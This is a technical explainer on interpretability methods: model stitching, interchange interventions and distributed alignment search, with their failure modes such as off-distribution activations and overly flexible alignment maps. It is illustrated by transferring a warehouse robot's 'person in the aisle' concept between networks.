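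A small example shows why training on the task can have this effect. Suppose the receiver tells cats from dogs by a single number $z$, which lies between −1 and 1 for ordinary pictures, and its loss on a cat is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. Multiplying the stitcher's output by ten cuts the loss on the clearest cats from 0.31 to about 0.00005 without changing any answers. Task-loss matching therefore rewards the larger output, while direct matching penalises it because 10 is far from the receiver's own value of 1.

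This is a serious problem for a transported goal, because the company fitted its "person in the aisle" probe to the old network's ordinary activations. The probe's threshold may be meaningless for activations of a kind that network never produced. The company could train a detector like this one on the old network and reject any stitcher whose outputs it flags.

Passing the detector would prove much less, because a map that sent every occupied aisle to a typical empty-aisle activation would produce ordinary activations that give the detector nothing to flag. The detector can identify unusual activations, but not ordinary ones that are wrong for the situation.

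### What direct matching leaves out

Direct matching can lose a rare direction of low variance with almost no increase in its loss, and it doesn't account for which directions the receiver's later layers depend on. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it did far worse than task-loss matching on ResNet-20, another convolutional network, and accuracy collapsed at several layers. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from their directly matched stitchers, even after thirty passes through the data, compared with four for the task-trained ones. They attribute this to the stitcher having no information about which directions to prioritise. The fitting method may also have contributed, since Hernandez and colleagues trained these stitchers step by step, whereas Balogh and Jelasity solved the least-squares problem directly.

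Balogh and Jelasity also found evidence in favor of direct matching. They tested whether its score tracks real differences between activations, which they measured by how accurately a linear probe could predict the image's class. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two types of network, which supports using direct matching to compare classifiers. But they measured only average accuracy at predicting the class, so the correlations could be just as high if the map lost some other concept.

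### Matching the later layers too

A stitcher can also train to reproduce what the receiver computes after the join. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg call their version functional latent alignment. Write $z_l(x)$ for the receiver's own activation at layer $l$ on input $x$, and $\hat z_l(x)$ for the stitched network's activation at the same layer. If the join is at layer $j$ and the receiver has $k$ layers, the stitcher minimises

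$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\|\hat z_l(x) - z_l(x)\|}{\|z_l(x)\|}\right], \qquad \sum_l C_l = 1.$$

The weights $C_l$ are equal by default. The sum stops before the output layer, and the method uses no labels. Putting all the weight on $l=j$ gives direct matching, up to the scaling, while putting it all on the last hidden layer comes close to "final feature matching", which *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* proposes.

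The choice of weights matters for the warehouse goal. Including later layers in the objective gives more weight to errors that those layers magnify, which corrects a weakness of direct matching. But if the later layers ignore the person signal, only the term at the join penalises losing it. With eight equally weighted terms, that penalty has an eighth of the weight it has in direct matching, and with final feature matching it has none. Adding later layers therefore protects information the old driving policy used, possibly at the expense of information that only the goal specification used.

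The foundation-model study shows how much the later layers can matter. It joined DINOv2, a large vision network trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text and, like DINOv2, has 24 layers. The stitcher was a small two-layer nonlinear network, and the task was to sort satellite photographs into 62 categories. Direct matching reduced the average error at the join to the order of 0.001, but the difference at the final layer was much larger, especially for early joins.

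The researchers also tried task-loss matching from three starting points. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the stitched network classified correctly, with DINOv2 as the sender:

| Starting point for task-loss matching | Join at layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1 | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Final feature matching | 51.7 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

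They suggest that starting from final feature matching also reduces the risk of off-distribution activations, because the stitcher learns to imitate the receiver before it learns the task. The accuracy figures do not test this. Testing it would require running an off-distribution detector on the finished stitchers. All of Balogh and Jelasity's task-trained stitchers also started from a good imitation of the receiver, and most still ended up producing off-distribution activations.

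As a control, the study inserted the same kind of stitcher into each network on its own. The hybrids generally beat these self-stitched networks, and the researchers conclude that stitching combines the strengths of both networks. At early joins, the control is weaker than it looks. DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 6 scored 41.5 per cent, but 46.7 per cent with no stitcher, so the training had not found a map as good as leaving the activations unchanged.

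A hybrid can also be more accurate overall and still lose some correct classifications. With SigLIP2 as the sender and a join at layer 22, the hybrid scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.9 and 68.9 for the self-stitched networks. Yet it misclassified 159 of the 1,612 test photographs that at least one of those networks classified correctly, including 40 that both got right.

Stitchers trained by final feature matching on 1.1 million general images did about as well as stitchers trained on the task's own images. On satellite photographs, the first group scored 53.8 per cent in one direction and 50.0 per cent in the other, compared with 54.7 and 50.8 per cent for the second. A company that lacks labels could therefore still fit a map on a broad collection that includes many people, as long as it can run both networks on the same images.

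### Cues that always coincide

Functional latent alignment seemed to repair stitching when its developers first tested it in 2025. They added to each training image a small pattern indicating its class. Task-trained stitchers came to rely on the patterns and did worse on clean images, where stitchers trained with functional latent alignment performed fairly stably. When the developers trained stitchers on only some of the classes, functional latent alignment also generalized better to the rest.

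Changing the training objective did not remove the odd results for distant layers. Stitching accuracy still depended on which layer was the sender, even though the new objective involved no task. This counts against Balogh and Jelasity's view that such results arise mainly because task-loss matching produces off-distribution activations. Some of the asymmetry may reflect what information each layer has kept or discarded.

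By 2026, Athanasiadis and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about all the objectives. They trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of one added pixel identified the class. It did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images, so it had learned little besides the pixel. They then used images with the added pixels to stitch it into a receiver network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. At deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver under every objective they tried, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

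Direct matching fails here for the same reason as in the warehouse with the ceiling lamp. The two cues always appear together in the data, so a map from "red pixel" to "typical cat activation" has a low error on every image with the pixel.

Their remedy is to change the data. For each training image, they adjust random noise over 200 steps until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as the original image. They then train the stitcher on these artificial images, with the receiver's response to each one as the target. If both networks discard the same information, the receiver responds to the artificial image much as it did to the original, and the stitcher learns a map that also works on normal images. If the sender encodes only the pixel, the receiver's input is close to noise, and the stitcher cannot learn the false translation. In the pixel experiment, the hybrid's agreement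 with the receiver on test images with the added pixels quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. Stitchers trained on class labels were unaffected, because their target does not depend on the receiver's response.

In the warehouse example, this method could reveal that the new network had learned to detect only the lamp. The search would produce images that the new network treats as an occupied aisle but in which the old network detects no person.

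A low score from this method shows that the networks ignore different things, but not whether those things include people in aisles. The artificial images also may not resemble anything a camera would record. In one test on a large transformer, the method failed to find the obvious map from a network to itself when the stitcher was trained to match only the receiver's output. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check these scores against.

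### What a failed stitch means

Balogh and Jelasity distrust task-loss matching when it succeeds, but accept its failure as evidence that two layers are functionally dissimilar. There is some logic to this, since task-loss matching may use any activation that gives the right answer, however strange, so failing such a lenient test seems significant. Smith and colleagues disagree because training may have missed a suitable linear map.

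The foundation-model results favour Smith and colleagues. With the same two networks, joined at layer 2 by the same type of stitcher, accuracy was 25.1 or 51.7 per cent depending on the starting point. A researcher who had tried only random starts would have wrongly concluded that the networks were incompatible at that layer. Balogh and Jelasity guard against this by starting from direct matching, but here that gave only 33.1 per cent. In the opposite direction, it did slightly worse than a random start, at 35.8 against 38.7 per cent.

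The type of stitcher also matters. With DINOv2 as the sender and the best training method, a linear stitcher at layer 2 scored 26.1 per cent, about half the score of the nonlinear one. At layer 22, however, a third, still more flexible design scored 67.3 per cent, lower than the linear stitcher's 69.6 per cent. More flexibility therefore does not guarantee a better result, and a failure with a flexible stitcher is ambiguous too.

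A failed stitch is stronger evidence that the networks really differ if stitching fails across several objectives, starting points and types of stitcher, while the same training methods succeed when each network is stitched to itself. For the warehouse company, any failure is reason enough not to use that map, although the new network may still be able to detect people.

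## Swapping a concept between networks to test its causal role

A stitching test replaces the receiver's whole activation and scores the final output, so it cannot show which part of the activation mattered. To test one concept, researchers can change only the part of an activation that seems to encode it and check whether the output changes as it should.

### Interchange interventions

The network first processes a source input, and the experimenter records the part of the activation that is supposed to encode the concept. The network then processes a base input, and the experimenter overwrites the same part of its activation with the recorded values before the later layers run. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. The correct output is the counterfactual answer, the one that would be right for the base input if only the concept's value came from the source.

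In the warehouse, the base could be a frame of an empty aisle and the source a frame of a different aisle with a person in it. After a successful swap of the "person" part, the goal specification should favour waiting, and every other reading should still describe the first aisle.

To work out the counterfactual answer, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about how the concept affects the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, express the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables and assign each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and on the matching part of the network always has matching effects. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how nearly this holds. For a set $S$ of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$, it is

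$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(b,s)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b \leftarrow s) = A(b \leftarrow s)\big],$$

where $N(b \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output after the swap and $A(b \leftarrow s)$ is the algorithm's. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. Two networks can therefore agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to swaps.

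### Distributed alignment search

A concept may be spread over many coordinates, so swapping individual coordinates can fail even when the network encodes the concept perfectly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network should output "true" only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neurons compute

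$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ,$$

and the output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose an experimenter thinks $h_1$ encodes the first input, and tests this with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Taking the first input from the source would make both inputs true, so the counterfactual answer is "true". But $h_1$ from the source is 0.60 and $h_2$ from the base is 0.94, which sum to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates, and swapping the first gives the right answer.

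Without the rotation, this is the only one of the 16 possible swaps that fails, so the accuracy is about 94 per cent. But only four of the swaps should change the output, so leaving the activation untouched would score 75 per cent overall. On those four, swapping without the rotation scores 75 per cent and leaving the activation untouched scores zero. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the output.

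Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data. Let $h^b$ and $h^s$ be the activations for the base and source. The alignment map $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the $k$ coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The new activation is

$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q h^b + D\,Q h^s\big].$$

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates $k$.
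2. Pair up base and source inputs, and use the hypothesised algorithm to compute each pair's counterfactual answer.
3. Rotate both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and run the later layers.
4. Adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to bring the outputs closer to the counterfactual answers, keeping the network itself frozen.
5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

Choosing $k$ originally took trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that learns $k$. The method is still a strong baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) proposes an alternative that matched or beat it in nearly every comparison on one benchmark but did worse in every comparison on another.

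Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another stores only the identity of the first object and does everything else in the last step. Both are always right, so we cannot tell which one the network resembles from its ordinary accuracy. In the network's first layer, swaps based on the first algorithm reached 100 per cent accuracy. Swaps of the first object's identity did not exceed 55 per cent at any layer, where guessing would give about 50. A search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 60 per cent for the first algorithm. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training.

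### One alignment map per network

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to swaps between networks. Each network $i$ has its own alignment map $Q_i = a_i U_i$, a rotation $U_i$ multiplied by a number $a_i$. To put a concept from network $j$ into network $i$, the experimenter computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_i h_i^b + D\,Q_j h_j^s\big].$$

If $i = j$, the scale cancels and the formula reduces to the one-network version. If $D$ selects every coordinate, nothing from the base remains and it becomes $h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}Q_j h_j^s$, which is an ordinary stitching layer. Networks of different widths need some padding or trimming. Comparing ten networks takes ten alignment maps, whereas stitching every ordered pair would take 90.

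With two networks, concepts can be swapped within each network and from each to the other, which gives four directions. Grant trains the maps on all four together and reports the accuracy of the worst direction, so a concept that transfers well one way but badly the other gets a low score. Swaps within each network also have to succeed, because the selected coordinates must affect the behaviour of the network they came from.

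### Passing the number three between two networks

Grant's main experiments use small networks that count. In the basic task, a network reads a start marker, between 1 and 20 objects, and a trigger. It must then output one response for each object, followed by an end marker. The count at any moment is the number of objects so far minus the number of responses so far.

Suppose the first network's activation is $(c, p)$, where $c$ is the count and $p$ is 0 while objects arrive and 1 once the network responds. Each object adds 1 to $c$, the trigger sets $p$ to 1, and each response subtracts 1 from $c$. When $p = 1$ and $c = 0$, the network outputs the end marker. The second network works the same way but encodes its state as $(-2p,\, 2c)$. If we leave the first network's activation unchanged, rotate the second's clockwise by 90 degrees and halve it, both have the form $(c, p)$.

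The first network has processed five objects, so its activation is $(5, 0)$. The second has processed five objects and the trigger, then given two responses, so its count is three. Its activation is $(-2, 6)$. Rotating that activation gives $(6, 2)$, and halving the result gives $(3, 1)$. Swapping only the first coordinate changes the first network's activation from $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$. When the trigger arrives, the first network should give three responses and then the end marker, although it received five objects. If one more object arrives before the trigger, it should give four responses.

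A stitching layer would have replaced the whole activation with $(3, 1)$, and the first network would have started responding before the trigger. The swap tests whether the count can be transferred without also transferring the second network's stage in the task.

In the real experiments, a trial counts as correct only if the network gets every predictable token right, including the end marker. Grant never swaps at the start marker, the trigger or the end marker, so the scores do not measure swaps at those points.

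### What the counting networks had in common

Grant trained recurrent networks, which update a single 128-coordinate activation as each token arrives. Every network was more than 99.99 per cent accurate on its own task. For two networks trained on the basic task, swaps worked with as few as four dimensions. Stitching was nearly perfect even with a rank-2 matrix.

A rank-2 stitcher places every mapped activation on a single plane in the receiver's 128-dimensional space. This is enough if the plane contains one suitable activation for each thing the receiver might have to do next. A swap keeps part of the base activation, so it must overwrite every coordinate that still affects the output, or remnants of the old count will interfere with the new one. Swaps within a single network also needed about four dimensions, so the higher requirement seems to come from how each network encodes its state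 rather than from a mismatch between the two networks. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because Grant measured stitching only in the direction used for training but measured swaps in their worst direction.

Other networks learned variants of the task. In one, the correct number of responses is the count modulo 4, so nine objects require one response. In another, it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Within each type of network, distributed alignment search found a single number variable that could be swapped successfully. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less accurate, and Grant concludes that the networks represent number differently.

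"Differently" here means that no rotation with a single overall scale aligns the encodings. An affine map might still align them if one network merely stretched some directions more than others. The modulo network may also have discarded information. It could treat five objects and nine alike without making a mistake on its own task, and swaps within it would still succeed. Sending "nine" from it to a network trained on the basic task would then fail because the modulo network had merged five and nine. Lost information and a different encoding could therefore produce the same accuracy scores.

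Grant found a more specific difference with networks trained on sums such as "3 + 4 = 7, + 11 = 18", which must track both the running total and the number of operations left. The count from the basic task could be swapped with the number of operations left, but less successfully with the running total. Restricting the totals to the same range, 1 to 10, improved the swaps with the running total a lot, but they still worked less well. Counting down the remaining steps resembles the basic task more than adding does, so two quantities that people would both call "number" need not be interchangeable.

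Swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer scored poorly, although their activations were fairly similar by CKA. Transformers can use information from earlier tokens, and previous work had found that transformers trained on this task recompute the count at every step, so changing the activation at one position has little lasting effect. For such cases, Grant also tests swaps at every position up to a chosen point. The warehouse company would need to do the same if its robot's network can use information from earlier frames. Otherwise, a swap might fail only because the network recovered the aisle's state from an older frame.

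### Directions that the sender ignores

Suppose we could split each network's activation exactly into coordinates $u$, which affect its output, and coordinates $e$, which do not. In these coordinates, any linear stitcher from network 1 to network 2 has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_2 \\ e_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & F \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ e_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_2 = A u_1 + B e_1.$$

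Task-loss matching rewards a useful $u_2$ wherever it comes from. Nothing forces $B$ to be zero, so the stitched network can run on information that the sender computes but never uses. Nothing constrains $C$ and $F$ either. A swap that selects exactly the $u$ coordinates instead gives

$$u_2^{\text{new}} = u_1^{\text{source}}, \qquad e_2^{\text{new}} = e_2^{\text{base}}.$$

The sender's ignored coordinates do not enter, and the receiver's keep their own values.

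Suppose the new network in the warehouse with the ceiling lamp has a person signal that controls its driving and a lamp signal that does not affect it. A stitcher could use either signal. But if Model Alignment Search selected the lamp signal, its swaps within the new network would fail, because moving "lamp on" into a frame of an empty aisle would not make that network stop the robot. Training on those swaps therefore pushes the alignment map towards the person signal.

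Grant acknowledges that this does not guarantee a clean separation. If the person and lamp signals always coincide, an equal mixture of their directions would pass the same swap.

### Toxic and non-toxic language models

Grant also compared fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three copies were trained on toxic text and three on non-toxic text. The broad label "toxic" included attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and the less preferred of two responses in human-feedback data. After a swap, the receiver was supposed to continue with the text the source model had written.

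Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic models. Someone could therefore learn something about an unknown model by comparing it with known toxic models, but little by comparing it with known non-toxic ones.

These swaps transferred everything that affected the output, not a separate concept of toxicity, so the difference could come from vocabulary, topic or style. Grant presents the experiment as a proof of principle, and it does not show that anyone could move a "this is harmful" signal from one model to another.

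### Transfers between networks in 2026

Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, moved single known values between separately trained systems. Each of the six systems consists of four linked copies of a small language model. The copies carry out a chain of arithmetic steps modulo 17, passing the running value as a message of two vectors. Marincat inserted a message from one system into another and checked whether the second system continued the calculation from the value in the message. Marincat fitted the maps between systems on nine of the 17 values and tested them on the other eight.

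Two systems that started from the same initial weights could exchange every value perfectly without a map, and another such pair could do so partially. Between systems with different initial weights, none of the 26 directions passed. Orthogonal maps were almost perfect on the nine values used to fit them, even at positions in the chain left out of the fitting, but averaged 35.6 per cent on unseen values, where guessing would give 5.9 per cent. More flexible maps did worse on unseen values, with 19.9 per cent for affine maps and 10.3 per cent for small nonlinear networks.

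Nine values provide few directions for fitting a map between vectors of 896 coordinates, so better maps may exist, and Marincat does not claim that alignment is impossible. But anyone who tested only the fitted values would have thought the orthogonal maps worked. A company transferring a graded concept between networks, such as the distance to the nearest person, should leave some distances out of the fitting and test the map on them.

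Two other studies replaced whole activations in language models. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map between models of 160 and 410 million parameters. The mapped activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the receiver's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, but inserting them cut the receiver's accuracy from 8.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The mapped vectors were also about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8 per cent. Reinserting the receiver's own activations by the same procedure left its accuracy unchanged, so the procedure did not cause the drop. The receiver already failed most of the questions, so a benefit would have been hard to detect in this setting, but the drop in accuracy is clear.

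*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested three pairs of models. For every pair, a learned map picked out the matching activation from 20 candidates in 45 to 50 per cent of cases. Inserting the mapped activations during text generation had an effect in only one pair. In that pair, the output matched the source question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. Those trials used only ten questions, so the positive result is tentative.

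All three studies fitted their maps to reproduce activations, as direct matching does, whereas Grant trains maps on the effects of the swap. These studies' failures show that a close match is not enough to make a transferred activation usable, but not that maps trained on swaps would fail between language models. *Weight Patching* (2026) also moves activations from a specialised model into its base model, but both models process the same input, so there is no counterfactual answer to check.

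Researchers can also compare networks without transferring anything. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the task. If two networks use the same algorithm, each network's activations should be at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants. They tested this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Their score averaged 0.43 between different methods based on sorting, but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, although every network was at least 96 per cent accurate. The test can detect when networks reach the same answers by different algorithms, but it does not show whether a map between networks preserves a particular concept.

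### Testing "a person is in the aisle"

For the warehouse, the source activation comes from the new network and the base activation from the old one. The company should check which action the goal specification favours after the swap, not only which driving command the old network outputs. If the old driving layers don't respond to people, a swap trained on driving commands would leave out the person signal.

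The test should include frames in which the usual cues disagree:

| Base frame, old network | Source frame, new network | Action the goal should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | Person, lamp on | Wait |
| Empty aisle | Person, lamp off | Wait |
| Empty aisle | No person, lamp on | Enter |
| Person in aisle | No person, lamp off | Enter |

A map that transfers only the lamp signal passes the first and last rows and fails the other two. The source frames should also show different shelves and bins from the base frames, so that the company can check that the swap leaves the shelf and bin readings unchanged.

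Randomly paired frames would be almost useless. If one frame in 10,000 contains a person, only about 0.02 per cent of pairs should change the favoured action, so a swap that did nothing would score 99.98 per cent. The company should score each row separately and look at the lowest result, much as Grant reports the worst direction. Failures may also be concentrated within a row, for example in badly lit aisles. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to find such failures within a single network. It links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for groups in which every input is linked to every other. The hypothesis explains inputs outside these groups badly.

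The company may be unable to test swaps into the new network, because that network has no goal specification and its driving layers may not respond to people. For networks that researchers can record from but not manipulate, Grant has a variant that compares the activation produced by a swap with a recorded activation that has the right values for each concept. But without swaps inside the new network, nothing in the training penalizes a map that uses the lamp, so the frames with conflicting cues matter even more.

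Passing this test would show that, for the kinds of frame tested, the transferred part of the new network's activation makes the old goal specification respond correctly to a person without disturbing the other readings the company checked. A low stitching loss cannot show this.

The transferred part might still not be a single concept of a person. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found coordinates in a language model that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Swapping them gave 100 per cent accuracy. A second search then split the same coordinates into the identities of the two words, with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The network had stored the identities of both words, from which the relation could be worked out later. In the same way, the "person" part might consist of "upright shape" and "reflective vest". It would pass every test with standing workers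 in uniform but could fail when a visitor crouched to pick something up.

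## When a swap gives the right answer by the wrong route

Researchers usually take high interchange-intervention accuracy as evidence that a network encodes a concept in the part of the activation they swapped. This inference can fail in two ways. A flexible alignment map can produce the counterfactual answers regardless of what the network computes. A swap can also create an activation that no input would produce, and the later layers may then reach the right answer through units that real inputs never activate.

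### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In distributed alignment search, the alignment map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if it could be any invertible function. They proved that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes every swap give the algorithm's counterfactual answer:

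1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the later layers give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
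5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold for most models in practice.

The proof builds a lookup table. In a simplified version, number the activations that real inputs produce as $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and let the alignment map be $\phi(h_i) = (i, i)$. Either coordinate identifies the input, so either one determines the value of every concept. Swapping the first coordinate from source $s$ into base $b$ gives $(s, b)$. No real input produces that pair unless $s = b$, so we can choose what it decodes to:

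$$\phi^{-1}(s, b) = \text{an unused activation that makes the later layers output } A(b \leftarrow s).$$

There are always unused activations left. If one activation gives a particular answer without a tie, so does every activation in a small region around it. That region contains uncountably many points, but there are only countably many real inputs and swaps between them.

Suppose frame 1 in the warehouse shows an empty aisle and frame 2 shows an occupied one. The table decodes $(2, 1)$ to some activation that leads to waiting, so the answer comes from the table and not from anything the network has learned about people. The network's ability matters only when the source and base are the same ($s = b$), because $(i, i)$ must decode to $h_i$. If the base and source always differ, a network that cannot do the task at all can still get a perfect score.

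### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps by using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They began with Geiger, Wu and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With an orthogonal map, accuracy for the algorithms that compare pairs dropped substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the results. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. On an untrained network, the most flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

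Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose internal algorithm they had chosen. Let P, Q and R each be the statement that a particular pair of objects matches. The expressions "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always have the same value, but the algorithms that compute them store different intermediate results. They trained one network to encode the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer. Orthogonal maps gave perfect accuracy for that algorithm and about 75 per cent for the other. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy for both, so accuracy no longer showed which algorithm the researchers had built in. The same happened when they trained a network on the second algorithm.

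The language-model test used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduces two people, then has one give something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm stores the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Orthogonal maps followed the model's ability more closely but sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of a task.

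Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. When they used separate names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random model but was still perfect on the fully trained one, where the orthogonal map also did reasonably well. They ran this check on only one model at one layer, but it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the ordinary split had not done.

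### How flexible should the map be?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly, but a nonlinear map may find concepts that the network does not use, and there is no accepted principle for deciding how much flexibility is too much.

How serious this is depends on how networks encode concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when trained to repeat sequences. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as nonlinear and the other paper counts as a multidimensional linear feature. The second description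 is more useful for a swap test, because a rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle and the test can then swap the whole plane. The lack of known nonlinear cases is only modest evidence that none exist, because most searches have used linear maps and would probably have missed them.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing that also requires dividing the network's variables into blocks, one for each concept. A company carrying over a goal needs this division because its goal specification has to read "person" from a particular place.

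### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps routinely produce activations outside the natural range, and using a linear map does not prevent this. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$, with the source at $(r, 0)$ and the base at $(0, r)$ relative to its centre. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

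Grant and colleagues also found that, in language models, three kinds of intervention produced distributions measurably different from the natural ones: swaps found by a version of distributed alignment search, shifts along the average difference between two classes, and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders.

Often this does no harm. If the later layers compute $\psi$, then a change $v$ for which $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ at every relevant activation $x$ cannot affect the answer. It is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning units that are silent on natural inputs but can influence the output. In one worked example, a small network answers A if any of three units is active and B otherwise. The experimenter adds the average difference between A and B activations to each B activation, hoping to turn it into an A:

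| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Shifted B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Shifted B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both shifts succeed, but the first does so only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural A activations. This undoes the false success, but it also undoes the success of the second shift, even though that shift used only unit 1.

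The damage may also not appear until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a context signal of 0.8 changes the answer for the first shifted activation to a third class, C. With natural activations, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to do this. A swap that looks correct in one part of a warehouse could therefore give a wrong answer in another.

### The dispute over dormant directions

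Makelov, Lange and Nanda had described a similar illusion in 2023. It combines a direction that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output with a "dormant" one that affects the output but never varies naturally. Suppose the new warehouse network has a lamp signal $\ell$, which is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and which its driving layers ignore. A second coordinate $q$ is zero on every real frame, but the robot would stop if it exceeded 0.5. Now swap the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a lamp-on source into a lamp-off base:

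$$(-1, 0) + \text{the diagonal part of } (2, 0) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The robot stops after the swap, so the network seems to use the lamp signal to determine when to stop. Swaps within the new network were supposed to prevent the alignment map from using signals that the network ignores. A dormant direction makes this safeguard fail, even though the map is only a rotation.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued, according to Sutter and colleagues' summary, that such illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods and depend on what one means by a cause. The two sides also disagreed about how common the illusions are in practice, which the example cannot show because it proves only that they are possible.

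To make the problem less likely, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy. In artificial data, alignment maps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and they had no general way to tell the two apart.

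### Planting pathways that stay silent

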